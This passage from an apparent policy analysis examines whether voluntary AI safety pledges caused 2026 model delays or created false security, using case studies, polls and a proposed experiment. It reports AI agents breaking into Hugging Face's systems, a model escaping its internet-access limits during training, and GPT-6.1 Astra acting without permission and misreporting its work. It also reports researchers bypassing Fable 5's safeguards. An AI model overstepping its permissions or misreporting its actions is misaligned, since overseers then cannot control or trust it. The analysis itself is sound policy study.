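No planned launch date is public, but in a post on X in October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". *Same Song, New Ticker*, an article on the sceptical commentator's blog Tech Trenches, quotes the post. June presumably refers to the 9 June launch of Claude Fable 5, a model for general use, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners.

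If Anthropic could have sold the model in February, the gap before the June launch was about four months, far longer than any testing window reported for 2025 and 2026. But as with GPT-4, it is uncertain when the model was ready, and Fable 5 may differ a good deal from what existed in February. Safeguards seem to have been part of the remaining work. Anthropic says that in the month before launch it moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on cyber safeguards.

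This case fits poorly with the competition view, which predicts that companies give safety reasons mostly when they lose little by waiting. According to Amodei, Anthropic lost much of its lead over its rivals by waiting. He had a motive to emphasize that loss, but the restriction itself is not in doubt.

Anthropic appears to have held Mythos back on its own judgement about an unusually capable hacking tool, rather than because of the Seoul pledge. The company had its own framework from September 2023, before the Seoul pledge. It dropped its written commitment to pause in February 2026, the same month the hold began by Amodei's account. If that commitment had been the reason Anthropic held models back, dropping it should have led to an earlier release of Mythos.

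### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 launched, the American government forced Anthropic to restrict it, according to a company statement reproduced in Willison (2026). The order barred foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The accompanying letter did not detail the government's national security concern.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

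The government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious this was, reporting that several weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same software flaws. It still trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. CAISI, the government's testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extremely strong.

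The Seoul pledge fails a hoop test as an explanation for the suspension. The pledge could have been necessary only if Anthropic had some choice about suspending the model, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company had none. The suspension also did not change the model's release date of 9 June, although customers lost access for longer than many delays last.

### GPT-5.6 and the White House request

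OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shows that a government can change a launch without giving an order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June, citing one source, that two White House offices had asked the company to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the American government had asked a domestic AI company to restrict a model before launch.

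The next day, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) confirmed the main point, announcing a limited preview at the government's request for partners whose names the company had shared with officials. OpenAI planned a general release within weeks and objected to the arrangement becoming "the long-term default", arguing that it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems.

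Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared the model after CAISI tested it, with OpenAI's technical staff in Washington to answer questions. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reported that OpenAI then set the general release for Thursday 9 July. OpenAI had not published its original date, but if it had planned a general release on 26 June, the request delayed it by 13 days.

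Most of the record suggests that OpenAI phased the release because of the government's request, although its announcement also gave another reason, that tests cannot capture every way people might use a model. If OpenAI had planned the phases itself, the request might have changed little. But OpenAI said publicly that this was not its preferred way to launch, and the restriction ended when the administration was satisfied. The company's own framework would not have blocked the model either, because OpenAI had judged it to be below the highest risk level for hacking.

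At most, the summits helped provide people who could carry out the tests on GPT-5.6. They encouraged governments to set up testing bodies, and one of those bodies carried out the tests that cleared the model. But the request came from the White House while officials were drawing up a testing process under the June executive order, and OpenAI's announcement mentions that order but no summit.

The announcement also included a restriction unrelated to safety. OpenAI planned to offer a much faster version of the model on Cerebras chips, at first only to selected customers while it added capacity. Counting every limited release as a safety measure would wrongly include this one.

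### OpenAI's August pause and GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest example of a link between a written threshold and a delay. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

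OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that the model met the threshold and that OpenAI had "delayed parts of Astra's development and release" while it strengthened its protections. Under the framework, a model at this level needs stronger safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI now judged its safeguards sufficient, and two days later it released the model, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called the company's most capable broadly deployed model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the main restriction, which was that only a group of testers initially got the most advanced hacking functions.

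OpenAI suspected that Astra had crossed the threshold, stopped some work, added safeguards, declared the remaining risk acceptable and launched the model. This is what one would expect if the threshold had affected the release. In an earlier account of the framework, OpenAI wrote that an advisory group reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then advises the company's leaders on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The leaders make the decision, as paragraph IV of the Seoul pledge allows.

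The length of the delay is unknown because OpenAI did not publish a planned release date. Astra came out 27 days after the August announcement, but some of those days would have gone into preparing the product anyway, and some of the slowdown had begun before the announcement.

The earlier slowdown was instead a response to the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks while it secured its research environment and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. The company acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the monitored work.

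OpenAI's framework doesn't fully explain that pause. The company wrote that it needed a broader approach than the current version provided, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. A security failure had exposed a danger during training, whereas much of the public debate about frameworks had concerned deployment. Without the break-in, OpenAI might still have delayed Astra's release to improve safeguards, but it would have had much less reason to stop training when it did.

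All three posts cite the framework, and none mentions a summit. OpenAI dates the framework to December 2023, five months before Seoul, so the Seoul pledge can't have caused the company to write it. The Bletchley summit, held the month before the framework, could have influenced it, but companies made no promise about thresholds there. The Seoul pledge could still have made it embarrassing for OpenAI to abandon its framework later, since the company had promised to keep one. Anthropic's revision in February suggests that such embarrassment had little effect.

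### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release the next version of its model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that it would not. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* said OpenAI was scrapping the release, while the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) described a delay. The accounts agree on the planned month and the reason, but leave it unclear whether the model might still be released.

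Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" in tests of whether it follows people's intentions. It went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe, and did not always report accurately what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model was less likely than before to give up on difficult tasks. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

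These reports don't mention any rule from the framework, so Jain's "bar" may have been an internal standard that nobody outside the company could check. The faults are also product defects, because a business that asks an assistant to tidy its files wants one that stays within its instructions and reports its work honestly. An ordinary software company with no safety policy might postpone such a product too, so this case is hard to attribute to one cause.

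The timing suggests other influences too. On 20 September another OpenAI model got around the limits on its internet access during training, and the company then stopped much of the work on its most capable models. According to Mint, OpenAI said the model was not GPT-6.1 Astra, but the incident may still have made managers more cautious. Altman had also just endorsed Amodei's call to slow the industry, and AI executives were already due to meet Trump the day after the announcement. The Seoul pledge also came before the announcement, but none of the reports shows that it or any of these events was decisive.

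### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced two changes in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if progress on safety was unsatisfactory by January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

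Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. Staff would move to security and alignment, the work of making models behave as people intend, and the company would build computing systems that better protect its model weights from theft. The essay presents these steps as voluntary moves towards principles that he wants American legislators to adopt, including blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. No published account attributes the delay to a summit.

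The blog Tech Trenches reasonably objects that outsiders saw neither the original November date nor the work that was supposed to start then. It also found an earlier mention of the decision in the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. Anthropic listed a recent choice to delay pretraining by more than a month among the risks to its business, and gave protection against theft as the reason. Because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences, even this critic believed that the company had delayed something.

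The prospectus is better evidence than the essay because Anthropic wrote it for investors, to whom a delay was bad news. It also shows that the company decided on the delay at least five weeks before announcing it as part of a programme to slow the industry, so any explanation of the motive has to fit the earlier date.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay, eleven days after they began trading. The rise can't be read as investors' verdict on the delay because, as Tech Trenches points out, funds that track MSCI's share indexes had to buy the stock that same day. If the delay did cause the rise, caution may have been profitable, which would remove the main reason the competition view gives for expecting companies to break their promises. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, noted that the company was facing growing criticism from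 AI safety advocates who had once been close allies, and winning them back would be another motive for the delay.

A six-week delay in starting training may not delay the launch by six weeks, since the company could train faster or shorten later stages. The pause on general release bears more directly on release dates, but Anthropic did not name the models or say when they would otherwise have come out. It had launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and updated versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, so the pause did not stop its business. Amodei nevertheless described the delays to internal and external launches as costly.

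### Meta and Google

Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2026 that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. It is not established how long the delay lasted or what rule, if any, led to it. Meta published its first framework between the Seoul and Paris summits. A document showing that Meta delayed the model because of this framework would link a delay to the pledge more strongly than anything in the OpenAI or Anthropic cases.

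United Daily News reported in October that Google had shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro. No safety explanation for the decision has come to light, and a company can drop a model because a better one is nearly finished. Companies routinely cancelled models before anyone promised to withhold dangerous ones.

### Weighing the causes

The table sets the answers to the five questions side by side.

| Model | Planned date | What happened | Reason given | Document or authority | Link to a summit |
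|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Mythos Preview** | Not published | Limited preview from April 2026 | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Anthropic's own decision | None found |
| **Claude Fable 5** | Came out on 9 June 2026 | Suspended 12 June, restored 1 July | Compliance with a government order | American export controls | None |
| **GPT-5.6** | Not published | Limited preview 26 June, general release set for 9 July | Government request, and uncertainty about capabilities | White House request | Indirect at most, through government testers |
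| **GPT-6 Astra** | Not published | Release began 3 September, with hacking functions restricted | Safeguards for a model at the Critical level | OpenAI's framework of December 2023 | Indirect at most |
| **GPT-6.1 Astra** | October 2026 | Shelved in September | Poor results in alignment tests | Unspecified internal standard | None found |
| **Anthropic's next model** | Pretraining from November 2026 | Start moved to January at the earliest | Security and alignment | Anthropic's own decision | None found |
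| **Muse model** | Not established | Delayed | Safety and security | Not established | Possible, through Meta's first framework |
| **Gemini 3.5 Pro** | Not established | Shelved | None found | None found | None found |

Government pressure is the best-supported cause for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, because officials acted before the companies changed course and the restrictions ended when officials agreed. The best-supported causes for GPT-6 Astra are OpenAI's framework and the security failure in July. The companies' own judgement seems to have been the main cause for Mythos, GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's next model, but outsiders know too little to tell concern about safety from concern about product quality or reputation.

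On the public record, a shortage of computing capacity explains only the restriction on the fast version of GPT-5.6. Shortages could have contributed to other decisions to delay, limit or withdraw a model without being mentioned. A company short of chips loses less by keeping a large model from the public, so it may find caution easier.

Law is a more serious alternative to the pledge as an explanation. When OpenAI kept to its framework in August, it may have been obeying California's law on safety frameworks, keeping its Seoul promise and following its own policy all at once. The law alone would probably have made it hesitate to ignore the framework. OpenAI's posts mention neither the law nor Seoul, so they don't help determine which of the two explains its decision.

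The companies' silence about the summits is only weak evidence that the pledges did not affect their delays. A company explaining a delay to customers has little reason to mention a pledge from 2024, even if the pledge shaped its procedures. Google defended its record on the Seoul pledge only after British lawmakers had accused it of a breach. If a company whose delay did depend on the pledge would leave the summit out of its announcement 70 per cent of the time, and any other company would do so 95 per cent of the time, silence lowers the earlier estimate of 27 per cent to about 22 per cent. Taken together, the two pieces of evidence leave the estimate roughly unchanged from its starting point.

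For OpenAI and Anthropic, the starting figure of 20 per cent may be too high, because their frameworks predate the Seoul pledge. The pledge could have been necessary to one of their delays only indirectly, for example if it led the company to keep a rule it would otherwise have dropped. The documents contain no evidence of this.

These cases count against the simplest form of the competition view, in which leading companies never slow down for safety. OpenAI stopped training for two weeks, and Anthropic withheld its best model from the public for months. But companies can do this without a summit pledge, and the 2026 decisions mostly followed new hacking abilities, security failures and requests from the US government.

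### Delays that never became public

The public cases are a biased sample of all delays. Companies are most likely to explain a delay when journalists have already heard of it, the government has forced it, or the announcement makes the company look responsible. A pledge to carry out risk assessments would be expected to cause short delays, such as four extra days to finish an assessment, and these will usually go unnoticed.

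Uneven disclosure could greatly distort how often pledges appear to delay releases. Suppose, as an invented example, that companies delay 20 models in a year, 12 of them for a few days because of tests they run only to keep a pledge, and 8 for several weeks because of security failures or government requests. If the public hears about 1 of the 12 and 6 of the 8, the pledge appears to account for 1 delay in 7, or 14 per cent, when it actually accounts for 60 per cent.

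Information about even the long delays of 2026 came out piecemeal. Outsiders learned in April that Anthropic was withholding Mythos, but Amodei did not give the dates of the hold until October. Anthropic first disclosed the delay to its next model among the risk factors in a prospectus, which it would not have had to publish if it had stayed private. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drawing on more than two dozen sources, that staff at both companies feared some unreleased models were too dangerous ever to release. If managers agree but do not announce it, researchers will have no release dates to study for those models.

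The sample can also exaggerate the effect of safety rules. A company with an uncompetitive model has a reason to describe its postponement as caution, and few outsiders could contradict it. A list of delays also leaves out launches that a pledge might have delayed but didn't, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released before UK AISI had seen it. To find out how often pledges stop launches, a researcher would also have to trace some of those decisions, choosing them before looking at the reasons.

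## Whether the pledges create false security

The 2026 decisions show why companies held models back, but the claim that the pledges create false security is about how everyone else responded to them. To prove it, a researcher would have to find people who learned of a pledge, thought it lowered risk by more than it did, and took fewer precautions as a result. No study appears to have followed all three steps in the same people, for the summit pledges or any other promise by AI companies. Partial evidence comes from experiments on environmental policy, opinion polls, and what legislators did after companies made promises.

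### What would count as evidence

Whether a pledge reassures people is the easiest part of false security to measure. A researcher can tell some people about a pledge, then ask everyone how dangerous they think frontier models are. If those who heard about the pledge give lower ratings, it has reassured them. Their reassurance may be justified, though, because a pledge can remove some risk.

Nobody knows how much risk the Seoul pledge removed, but its terms and much of its record are public, so a researcher can check people's beliefs against those. A survey could ask how many of the twenty signatories had published a safety framework by the end of March 2025 (twelve had), whether the pledge requires outside tests before release (it doesn't) and whether a government can use it to stop a release (it can't). If the average guess is 17 companies, people overestimate compliance by five. For the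 White House promises of 2023, the survey could compare people's guesses with the 53 per cent score that Wang and colleagues gave companies based on their public documents, although that score measures disclosure rather than safety.

Reliance on the pledges is the hardest part to show, because it requires evidence of both a decision and the reason for it. The decision might be a legislator's vote, a government's budget for testing models, or a hospital's choice to use a model without checking it first.

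| | Supports the charge | Counts against it | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Belief** | People who read a pledge rate frontier models as safer than similar people who did not read it. | Reading it changes nothing, or makes people more worried. | People trust AI companies in general, which may have nothing to do with a pledge. |
| **Shortfall** | Readers overestimate how many companies complied, or think a government can block a release. | Readers describe the terms and the record accurately. | Testing windows shrink after a pledge. |
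| **Reliance** | A minister drops a bill or cuts a testing budget because of the pledge, and papers from before the decision confirm the reason. | Legislators who know the pledge well support stricter law, or use the pledge to draft it. | No law passes after a pledge, or a minister cites the pledge to defend a decision already taken. |

Shorter testing shows that a pledge was too weak to protect the testers' time, but not whether it created false security. If ministers notice the fall in testing days and pay for more independent tests, nobody has been falsely reassured. After the same fall, they could instead tell parliament that experts are checking every model and cancel the funding for independent tests, which would give false reassurance.

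### Experiments on voluntary environmental programmes

The best evidence on reliance comes from outside AI. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested whether companies can prevent strict laws by adopting modest restraints of their own. The experiments covered six environmental issues and involved three groups that press for environmental rules: voters, activists and government officials. The conservation group Audubon helped recruit the activists.

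Modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek more drastic government regulation, especially when every company in the industry had joined. The result for officials matters most here because they can act on their views directly. It also shows that the effect isn't limited to people who know little about policy.

When a government fails to pass a law after companies make a promise, the political record usually can't show whether the promise was the reason, since the law might have failed anyway. In their experiment, Malhotra and colleagues compared people who differed only in what they had read, so reading about the voluntary programme must have caused the difference in their answers.

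Less support for a law does not necessarily reflect false security, however, because a well-informed voter may reasonably see less need for one if companies have already cut their pollution. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* notes that displacing regulation can be beneficial, since self-regulation may cost less to run. But the benefits of self-regulation may be smaller than those of a law, and they depend on companies doing what they claim. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) presents a theoretical model in which the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays.

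The finding about industry-wide membership suggests that an AI pledge would reassure people more if the whole industry signed it. The Seoul pledge lacks most of the leading Chinese developers. A pledge signed by every well-known American developer might do more to reduce demand for an American law. This extrapolates from experiments about pollution, and people may trust AI companies less than the companies in those experiments.

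### What AI studies have measured

We have found no published AI experiment so far that shows people a real pledge and then measures their support for a law. Three studies come close, but each lacks a different part of this design.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in purpose, in whether they were national or international, and in whether government authorities or technology firms would write the rules. This design can show whether people mind companies writing the rules, but not whether companies' existing promises weaken support for a law.

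*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) comes closer to testing reassurance. The researchers asked members of the public and AI researchers to imagine working at a company whose largest model had feelings. They told one group that the company had safeguards against the model suffering, told another that it had none, and told a third nothing about safeguards. All respondents then rated their support for the project. A study of the summit pledges could use the same three groups, but it would need to ask about laws and use a promise whose record researchers can check.

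The third study, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), found that people who trusted AI companies tended to be less supportive of strong regulation, but this link was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for how risky people thought AI was. This is what we would expect if trust lowers perceived risk, and lower perceived risk weakens demand for law. But the researchers did not change anyone's level of trust, so it might instead be that seeing little danger makes people more likely to trust the companies.

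### What the polls show

American demand for AI regulation doesn't appear to have weakened as the pledges accumulated, which it should have done if they had reassured the public on a large scale. In July 2023, around the time of the first White House promises, 82 per cent of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). Support for regulating AI then rose between YouGov's 2023 and 2024 surveys on the regulation of many industries.

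In spring 2024, around the time of the Seoul summit, the University of Maryland found that very large majorities in both parties supported broad federal powers over AI. RCR Wireless' *UMD survey finds bipartisan support for AI regulation* (2025) reports similar results from the university's summer 2025 survey of 1,202 adults, with 79 per cent in favour of government certification and 78 per cent in favour of audits. A January 2025 poll of 1,228 people, described in Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*, found 73 per cent support for mandatory safety measures together with approval by a government board before deployment, a much stronger requirement than any summit pledge.

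People also seem sceptical of rules that AI companies propose for themselves. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 43 per cent of respondents thought the regulations AI companies had suggested were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and only 9 per cent thought the main aim was to protect the public. A third felt they did not know enough to judge, and a pledge might sway them more.

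Reuters and Ipsos ran the best-timed poll, surveying voters from 30 September to 5 October 2026, just after six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reported that 57 per cent of registered voters felt the Trump administration had not taken the risks seriously enough or at all, and that 80 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of Republicans wanted stricter regulation. Some 62 per cent thought AI could get out of control and threaten humanity's future, about the same as in August 2025.

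In a Quinnipiac University poll also published after the accord, 86 per cent of respondents wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, and 74 per cent had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64 per cent of respondents to an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October thought AI was developing too fast.

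These figures make it hard to argue that pledges have given most Americans a false sense of security, but they don't rule out a smaller effect. Demand for regulation might have been even higher without the pledges, especially after the break-ins by AI agents in 2026. The pollsters don't appear to have asked whether people had heard of a pledge, and someone who has never heard of the Seoul commitments can't rely on them. The answers can also be ambiguous. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reported that 54 per cent of voters gave the technology industry a great deal of responsibility for AI regulation, slightly more than gave it to the federal government. They may have meant that they trust the industry to regulate itself, or that they blame it for the problem.

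All of these polls are American, and nearly all cover the general public. No national poll would detect a false sense of security among a few dozen ministers and legislators, which could do more harm than one among millions of voters.

### An experiment with the Seoul text

The missing experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers would assign people at random to three groups:

1. The first group reads the eight numbered paragraphs of the Seoul pledge.
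2. The second reads the same paragraphs and a one-page record of compliance.
3. The third reads a passage of similar length about something unrelated to AI.

The record given to the second group should include successes as well as failures, or the comparison would only measure how people react to bad news. It could list which signatories had published a framework and when, and summarise both the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause.

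Everyone would then answer the same questions:

- How likely is it, from 0 to 100, that a frontier model will cause a catastrophe in the next ten years?
- Do you support a law that lets a regulator block the release of a dangerous model?
- How would you divide £100 million between independent tests of AI models and other public services?
- How many signatories published a framework, and can a government use the pledge to stop a release?
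- Would you like to send your representative a message about AI regulation, for or against?

The last question measures behavior rather than opinion. A version for business customers could give them a real choice between keeping part of their payment and spending it on an independent check of a model.

Suppose, with invented results, that 75 per cent of the third group support the law, compared with 69 per cent of those who read only the pledge and 74 per cent of those who also read the record:

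Effect of the pledge alone = 69 − 75 = −6 points

Effect of the pledge with its record = 74 − 75 = −1 point

Five of the six points would then disappear once people knew how companies had behaved, as expected if the pledge creates false security. If support were 69 per cent in both of the first two groups, the pledge would still have reduced support for the law, but not because people were unaware of the companies' record. If all three groups gave the same answers, people would not be relying on the pledge, at least when answering a survey.

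Support could also rise among people who read the pledge, because it describes severe risks that some of them will not have considered. The third group is needed to detect this effect.

The experiment would not suffer from the shortage of data that makes release dates so hard to study. To detect a fall in support from 75 to 70 per cent with the usual 5 per cent test and 80 per cent power, each group needs about:

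(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250 people

Three groups of 1,250 would require 3,750 people, close to the 3,600 voters in the University of Maryland's 2024 survey. Detecting a fall of 3 points would require about 3,400 people per group.

Surveying officials would be harder because there are fewer of them, but Malhotra and colleagues showed that researchers can recruit them. It would also be worth telling some respondents that every leading developer had signed and others that several had not, since industry-wide membership made such a difference in the environmental experiments. Because few people outside a survey read eight paragraphs of commitments, a fourth group could see only a news headline about the summit. Asking everyone again after two weeks would show whether the effect lasts.

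### Britain after Bletchley

Without such an experiment, the main evidence of reliance on the pledges is what governments did. A pledge displaced a law only if lawmakers were willing to pass the law and held back because of the pledge.

Britain is a weaker example of false security than it first appears. The Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* reported that on the last day of the Bletchley summit, Sunak hailed the deal on testing models and argued that Britain should not rush into regulation. But his stated reason was that the government needed to understand AI first, not that the companies' promises were enough.

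Britain was also reluctant to regulate AI long before the summit. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, in 2018 a House of Lords committee judged existing regulation sufficient and recommended a voluntary code on telling people when AI makes significant decisions about them. In a July 2022 policy paper, the government preferred guidance and voluntary measures to new burdens on developers. The Bletchley agreement may have made this policy easier to defend, but there is little sign that the agreement caused it.

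The British government elected in July 2024, weeks after the Seoul summit, promised to regulate the most powerful models. This suggests that the pledges had not convinced British politicians that a law was unnecessary. The government had not passed the law when *From Turing to Tomorrow* came out in 2025, and it is unclear whether the pledges contributed to the delay.

A voluntary arrangement can also discourage a government from acting even when the government has no false sense of safety. In September 2026 Britain declined to join an initiative on global AI rules led by Norway and Finland and supported by more than twenty countries. Hughes reports in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* that Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister who wanted Britain to sign, suggested that Britain wanted to stay aligned with the United States partly because of its special access to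 American models through UK AISI. If Jones is right, ministers may have understood the dangers and still avoided a step that might have ended that access.

That is only one politician's reading of the government's motives, and there is evidence against it. Hughes reports that British officials told AI companies they expected full visibility of new models, and that developers faced the threat of legislation to ensure it. Officials would not have needed that threat if they had been content with voluntary access.

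### The White House accord

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a better test of displacement, because American legislators already had mandatory bills in front of them. It isn't a summit pledge, but it is also voluntary, and Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia all signed it. According to Infosecurity Magazine, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

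1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and deployment. They cover hacking, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from getting into other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

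The third layer is firmer than the Seoul pledge, which leaves outside evaluation to the company's discretion. But the auditor examines the company's controls, and none of the four layers requires a finished audit before a launch. The accord sets no penalties for companies that don't comply.

Trump nevertheless called it "morally binding" and argued that AI companies could police themselves without further regulation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. This is the clearest case found of a political leader treating a voluntary promise as a reason not to legislate. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggested that the arrangement might help by "quelling some of the concerns fueling calls for further AI regulation".

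The accord probably did not change Trump's mind, because he opposed AI regulation before it. Earlier in September he had told the United Nations that his country "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI, and he had already dismissed safety concerns as a hoax.

The bills had also run into trouble before the companies signed anything:

- In June, members of both parties introduced a 269-page bill that would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year and frozen state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).
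- On 14 September, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Their draft would also have overridden state laws.
- By 17 September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the floor of the House, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. One of them would have required outside audits and incident reports from developers of advanced AI.

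The accord therefore can't have caused the initial delay, but it could have prolonged it, since Mike Johnson, then the Speaker of the House, attended the White House meeting. A letter from him refusing to schedule a vote because the companies had already agreed to audits would be strong evidence of displacement, but no such letter has been found. Lawmakers were in any case due to be away until after the elections of 3 November, which left them little time to pass anything.

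Interest in mandatory rules grew after those elections. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, though many of them may have been thinking of electricity bills. The firm also found support in both parties for a compulsory risk framework for frontier developers. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to lead the Senate's commerce committee, wants enforceable standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*.

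The accord had not ended the demand for law two months later, if that was its purpose. New bills may still fail, but this would not by itself show that the accord was the cause. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Either requirement could stop a bill regardless of the accord.

Anthropic, one of the signatories, has drafted a federal bill that would require the largest developers to test for serious risks, publish safety plans and accept regular reviews by registered outside evaluators, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A company trying to avoid all regulation would be unlikely to propose such a bill. The bill grew out of a framework that Anthropic published in June, so the accord did not inspire it.

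But the draft would also override some state laws, and it would let the government block a model only if it persuaded a federal judge that the model could soon cause over $1 billion of damage, or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. A critic could see this as the strategy that Malhotra and colleagues studied, with a modest law in place of the modest voluntary programme. Whether that is fair depends on what Congress would otherwise pass. The draft adds protection if the alternative is no federal law and weaker state laws, but it might provide less than the Senate negotiators' proposal.

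### Pledges that became law

Some of what companies promised in Seoul is now compulsory. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, also covers risk assessment and outside evaluation. If the pledges had satisfied legislators, these rules would probably not exist, at least not in a form so close to the pledges.

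It is harder to show that the Seoul pledge led to laws requiring a framework with thresholds, because the pledge drew on frameworks that three companies had already published. Such a law could be based on the pledge or directly on the companies' documents, and the wording would look much the same. A drafting note that cites the Seoul text as the reason for a clause would show where that clause came from. Baker Botts found similar borrowing at a later stage, in Anthropic's draft federal bill, which uses language from California's AI laws.

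Legislators also went beyond the pledge in places. The EU's code, which sets a norm of 20 working days for most outside tests, is more specific than the Seoul text. This suggests that the pledge did not limit how far later rules could go. Someone who believes the pledges displaced stricter rules could answer that, without them, legislators might have started from a stricter idea, such as the gates before deployment that participants discussed at Bletchley. The chair's record shows that participants knew of that option, but it doesn't show that governments left it aside because of the companies' promises.

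### Pledges as a basis for scrutiny

A pledge can also make people more watchful. In a letter, British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul pledge with its late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, using the pledge as a standard for judging the company. The causal link is unusually clear here, because they could not have made that accusation without the pledge. They might still have criticised the late report, but their complaint would have been weaker. The letter is also direct evidence against false security among its signatories, who knew about the pledge and did not assume that Google was keeping it.

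Enforcement would be even stronger evidence. The Cato Institute notes that companies' public promises might allow the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices in the United States, to punish a company that breaks them. Courts might also treat the accord as the standard of care for the whole industry, including companies that did not sign. If either happened, the pledge would have been necessary to the outcome, and people who relied on it would have been less mistaken than they seemed.

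So far, false security from the pledges is only a possibility. Cato itself asks which agency would decide whether a company's internal controls are "robust", and whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action. The Seoul pledge would probably be harder to enforce than the accord, because a company can answer many complaints by pointing to phrases such as "as appropriate" and "if at all".

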